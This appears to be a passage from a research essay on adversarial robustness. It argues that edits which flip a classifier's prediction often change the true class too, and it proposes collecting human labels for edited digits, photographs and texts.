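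The standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per colour value is much smaller, but class changes still occur within it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked photographs that fooled what was then the most robust network. A photograph counted as still showing its original class if two of the four chose that class, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

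By this rule, the network was truly wrong on 1,902 of the photographs (72%). About 11% clearly showed a different class, and most labellers chose the same class as the network. The remaining 17% showed no clear class. Leaving out the last two groups raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The true share of mistakes may be lower than 72%, because the rule still counts a photograph as a cat when two labellers call it a cat and two call it a dog.

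*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) names two kinds of error in text classifiers. An error is "fickle" if the prediction changes when the correct label doesn't, and "obstinate" if the prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. The paper tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two sentences are paraphrases. Standard training against fickle errors could make these models more prone to obstinate ones.

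Some tasks have an oracle that is always right, whereas people can disagree about how to label photographs and sentences. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) used networks that predict which links belong to a graph's minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point. Suppose a single road, costing 8, joins two towns. If a new village gets a road to only one of the towns, the old road stays in the tree. If the village gets roads to both towns, each costing less than 8, the towns can be connected through the village and the old road is no longer in the tree.

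Dong and Qin trained a network to ignore added links that leave the tree unchanged. Wrong changes fell from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. But the network reacted to only 66% to 79% of the added links that did change the tree, down from 97.6%. It still reacted to about 99.5% of changes in the cost of existing links, so a check based on those alone would have missed the loss. Tests for over-invariance should therefore use edits similar to those the network was trained to ignore.

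The loss was also avoidable. When Dong and Qin ran the original network separately on each block of the graph, so that links in one block could not affect predictions in another, all the wrong changes they had seen disappeared and the correct ones remained. The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe comes from measuring input changes with a distance that doesn't fit the task, and a classifier can avoid it when someone knows the task's structure exactly.

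### Which reachable classes are correct readings?

The XA-L0 penalty does not describe handwriting so exactly, and its budgets allow edits that turn one numeral into another. The middle budget in the digit experiment, 350, allows a complete stroke two pixels wide and ten long, or 20 pixels. One of the edits by Tramèr and colleagues turns a 3 into a 5 by changing the same number of pixels.

At least 28 of the 100 digits had an edit within the largest budget, 700, that made people see another numeral. Half of the successful few-pixel edits changed 25 pixels or fewer, so by the k² limit used for the decision tree, they used at most 625 of the budget. The count of 28 is a minimum because it comes from one automatic edit per digit, while Kuriabov and colleagues searched for nine wrong digits from each image.

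At that budget they count all 900 moves on the neural network as vulnerability. They report no human labels for the edited images, so the number of real mistakes is unknown. It is probably large, because the smallest edit that changes the classifier's prediction may be much smaller than one that would change a person's answer. The random forest's very low score is ambiguous in the opposite way, since a forest that still outputs "4" when the image has become a 9 is wrong, yet this error improves its score.

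### A second matrix, filled in by people

A human reference matrix would resolve much of this. It has the same rows as the class-transition matrix, but its columns count the labels that people give to the same edited inputs, with an extra column for "unclear". Researchers could build one as follows:

1. Save the edited images from every search, including those that did not change the prediction.
2. Mix them with unedited images and show each to about ten people, who see neither the original nor the prediction.
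3. Let people choose any digit or "no clear digit".
4. Record a label if at least 70% agree, and "unclear" otherwise.

The two matrices must then be compared image by image, because equal totals can come from different images. Suppose a search moves 40 of 100 handwritten 4s to 9:

| People's label for the edited image | Images | Verdict on the move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | error |
| A digit other than 4 or 9 | 2 | error |
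| 9 | 12 | correct change |
| No agreement, or no clear digit | 8 | unclear |

The entry of 40% then splits into 20% errors, 12% correct changes and 8% unclear moves. The classifier may still make errors on the images whose changes were correct, because a different edit within the budget might change the prediction to 9 while the image still looks like a 4. Showing people several edits for each move would catch more of these errors. People also need to label the images that kept their prediction, since any they call a 9 are over-invariant errors.

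Collecting human labels for edited digits is feasible. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected 116,715 answers about 19,943 generated digits from 246 people, or roughly 470 answers per person. At that rate, 20 people could label each of 900 edited digits ten times. Wei and colleagues discarded the answers of another 154 participants who failed attention checks, so a study should recruit more people than it needs.

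Their results suggest that the "unclear" column could be large. They generated images near the boundaries between classes, and people disagreed about more than half of them. The search for reachable classes also tends to stop near a boundary. But their images came from a generator steered towards two digits at once, so the share of unclear images may differ for stroke edits.

The result can depend on the rule for calling an image "unclear". *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit as label-preserving if the most common human label stays the same. If 40% of people see an edited 4 as a 4, 30% as a 9 and 30% as something else, the label is preserved under this rule but "unclear" under the 70% rule. A similar choice mattered in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade image edits. People judged whether small additions to a picture altered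 the edit itself. For one addition, an inset, 2 of 30 answers were "yes", and 11 of 30 were either "yes" or "slightly". The researchers had rightly decided beforehand to count only "yes".

The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people tend to rate two sentences as similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. Showing raters only the edited input and asking for its class avoids this problem.

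An AI model could label the images more cheaply, but it may share the classifier's mistakes. On the 2,629 attacked photographs, GPT-4 chose the original class 44% of the time, while people chose it about 64% of the time. Newer models may do better. Wei and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.08 between one network's uncertainty about their digits and people's uncertainty. After they fine-tuned the network on human answers, the correlation was 0.74. Answers from a small panel of people could therefore be used to train a model that labels the remaining images.

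### How often do edits keep their label?

Studies of word substitutions differ widely on how much the edits change people's labels. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that people classified edited film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals, probably because long reviews contain enough unchanged words to make the label clear. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people gave the original label to 72% of the edited texts and 89% of the unedited ones. The edits thus lowered agreement with the original label by about 17 points, and the other 11 points reflect ordinary disagreement. For five of the nine attack methods, agreement was significantly lower than for the unedited texts.

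The share is lower still when we count only edits that flipped a classifier's prediction. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to write the substitutions. Independent readers judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which "enthusiastic" has replaced "amateurish". A changed prediction there is not a mistake, because the edit changed the review's meaning.

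Recent attacks still often change the meaning of the text. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people judged that 7% of the edited texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack used a language model to find replacement words that fit the context, and a word's opposite often fits too. These figures overstate how often the original label stopped being correct, because a text can change its meaning and still belong to the same class.

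Strict editing rules can keep the correct answer unchanged. *EST-PRM* (2026) edited worked solutions to mathematics problems to test programs that grade reasoning. Three experts checked a sample of 500 without knowing which edit had been made. For one kind of edit, 99.2% of the solutions kept their final answer and 96.4% kept valid reasoning. Unlike a film review, a worked solution has a definite structure that an editing program can work within.

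People who check generated images are seldom asked about the class. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, asked five people whether edited pictures still showed the same item, such as one particular dog. The share of pictures judged to do so ranged from 19% for a recolouring method to 97% for their own method. These figures probably understate how many edits kept their class, since a recoloured corgi may look like a different dog but is still a corgi. Their method generated ten candidates for each picture. When it chose the successful candidate with the lowest confidence in the wrong class, 97% kept their identity, and when it chose the one with the highest, 88% did. Pushing harder towards the target class seems to remove some of the original content.

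Other studies measure how edits look. The 346 participants in the study by Fazlija and colleagues rated how realistic pictures looked, and noticed the edits made by all six methods tested. In *EditInspector* (2025), people found that 85% of edits made from written instructions followed those instructions, but 38% had significant visual flaws. An edit can be obvious or clumsy without changing the image's class, so neither result can be used to fill in a human reference matrix.

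### When the true class need not stay fixed

Some uses of reachable classes, such as counterfactual explanations, don't depend on whether the changed prediction is a mistake. Freiesleben allows the new prediction in a counterfactual explanation to be correct. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that $2,000 more income would have led to approval, and this advice is better if someone with that income really is a safer borrower. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) requires, for explanations in general, that a model ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones.

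Kuriabov and colleagues also use changed predictions to judge whether a measurement is precise enough. Suppose a predicted diagnosis changes when a blood value moves by 0.2, but the instrument is accurate only to within 0.5. The doctor should then repeat the test or use a better instrument, whichever diagnosis is right. Likewise, a correct prediction that a tiny edit can change should be checked, even if the edit would also confuse a person.

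This reply justifies the search and the list of reachable classes, but it doesn't justify calling their total "vulnerability". That word implies that the classifier is at fault, and for images and text, only labels for the edited inputs can show that it is.

In tables, even a panel may be unable to tell whether a changed prediction is a mistake. Suppose the income on a loan application is raised by $2,000. If the applicant got a better-paid job, the risk of default may have fallen, and approval may be correct. If the applicant lied, the risk hasn't changed, and approval is a mistake. The edited row is identical in both cases, so nobody can label it without knowing why the figure changed.
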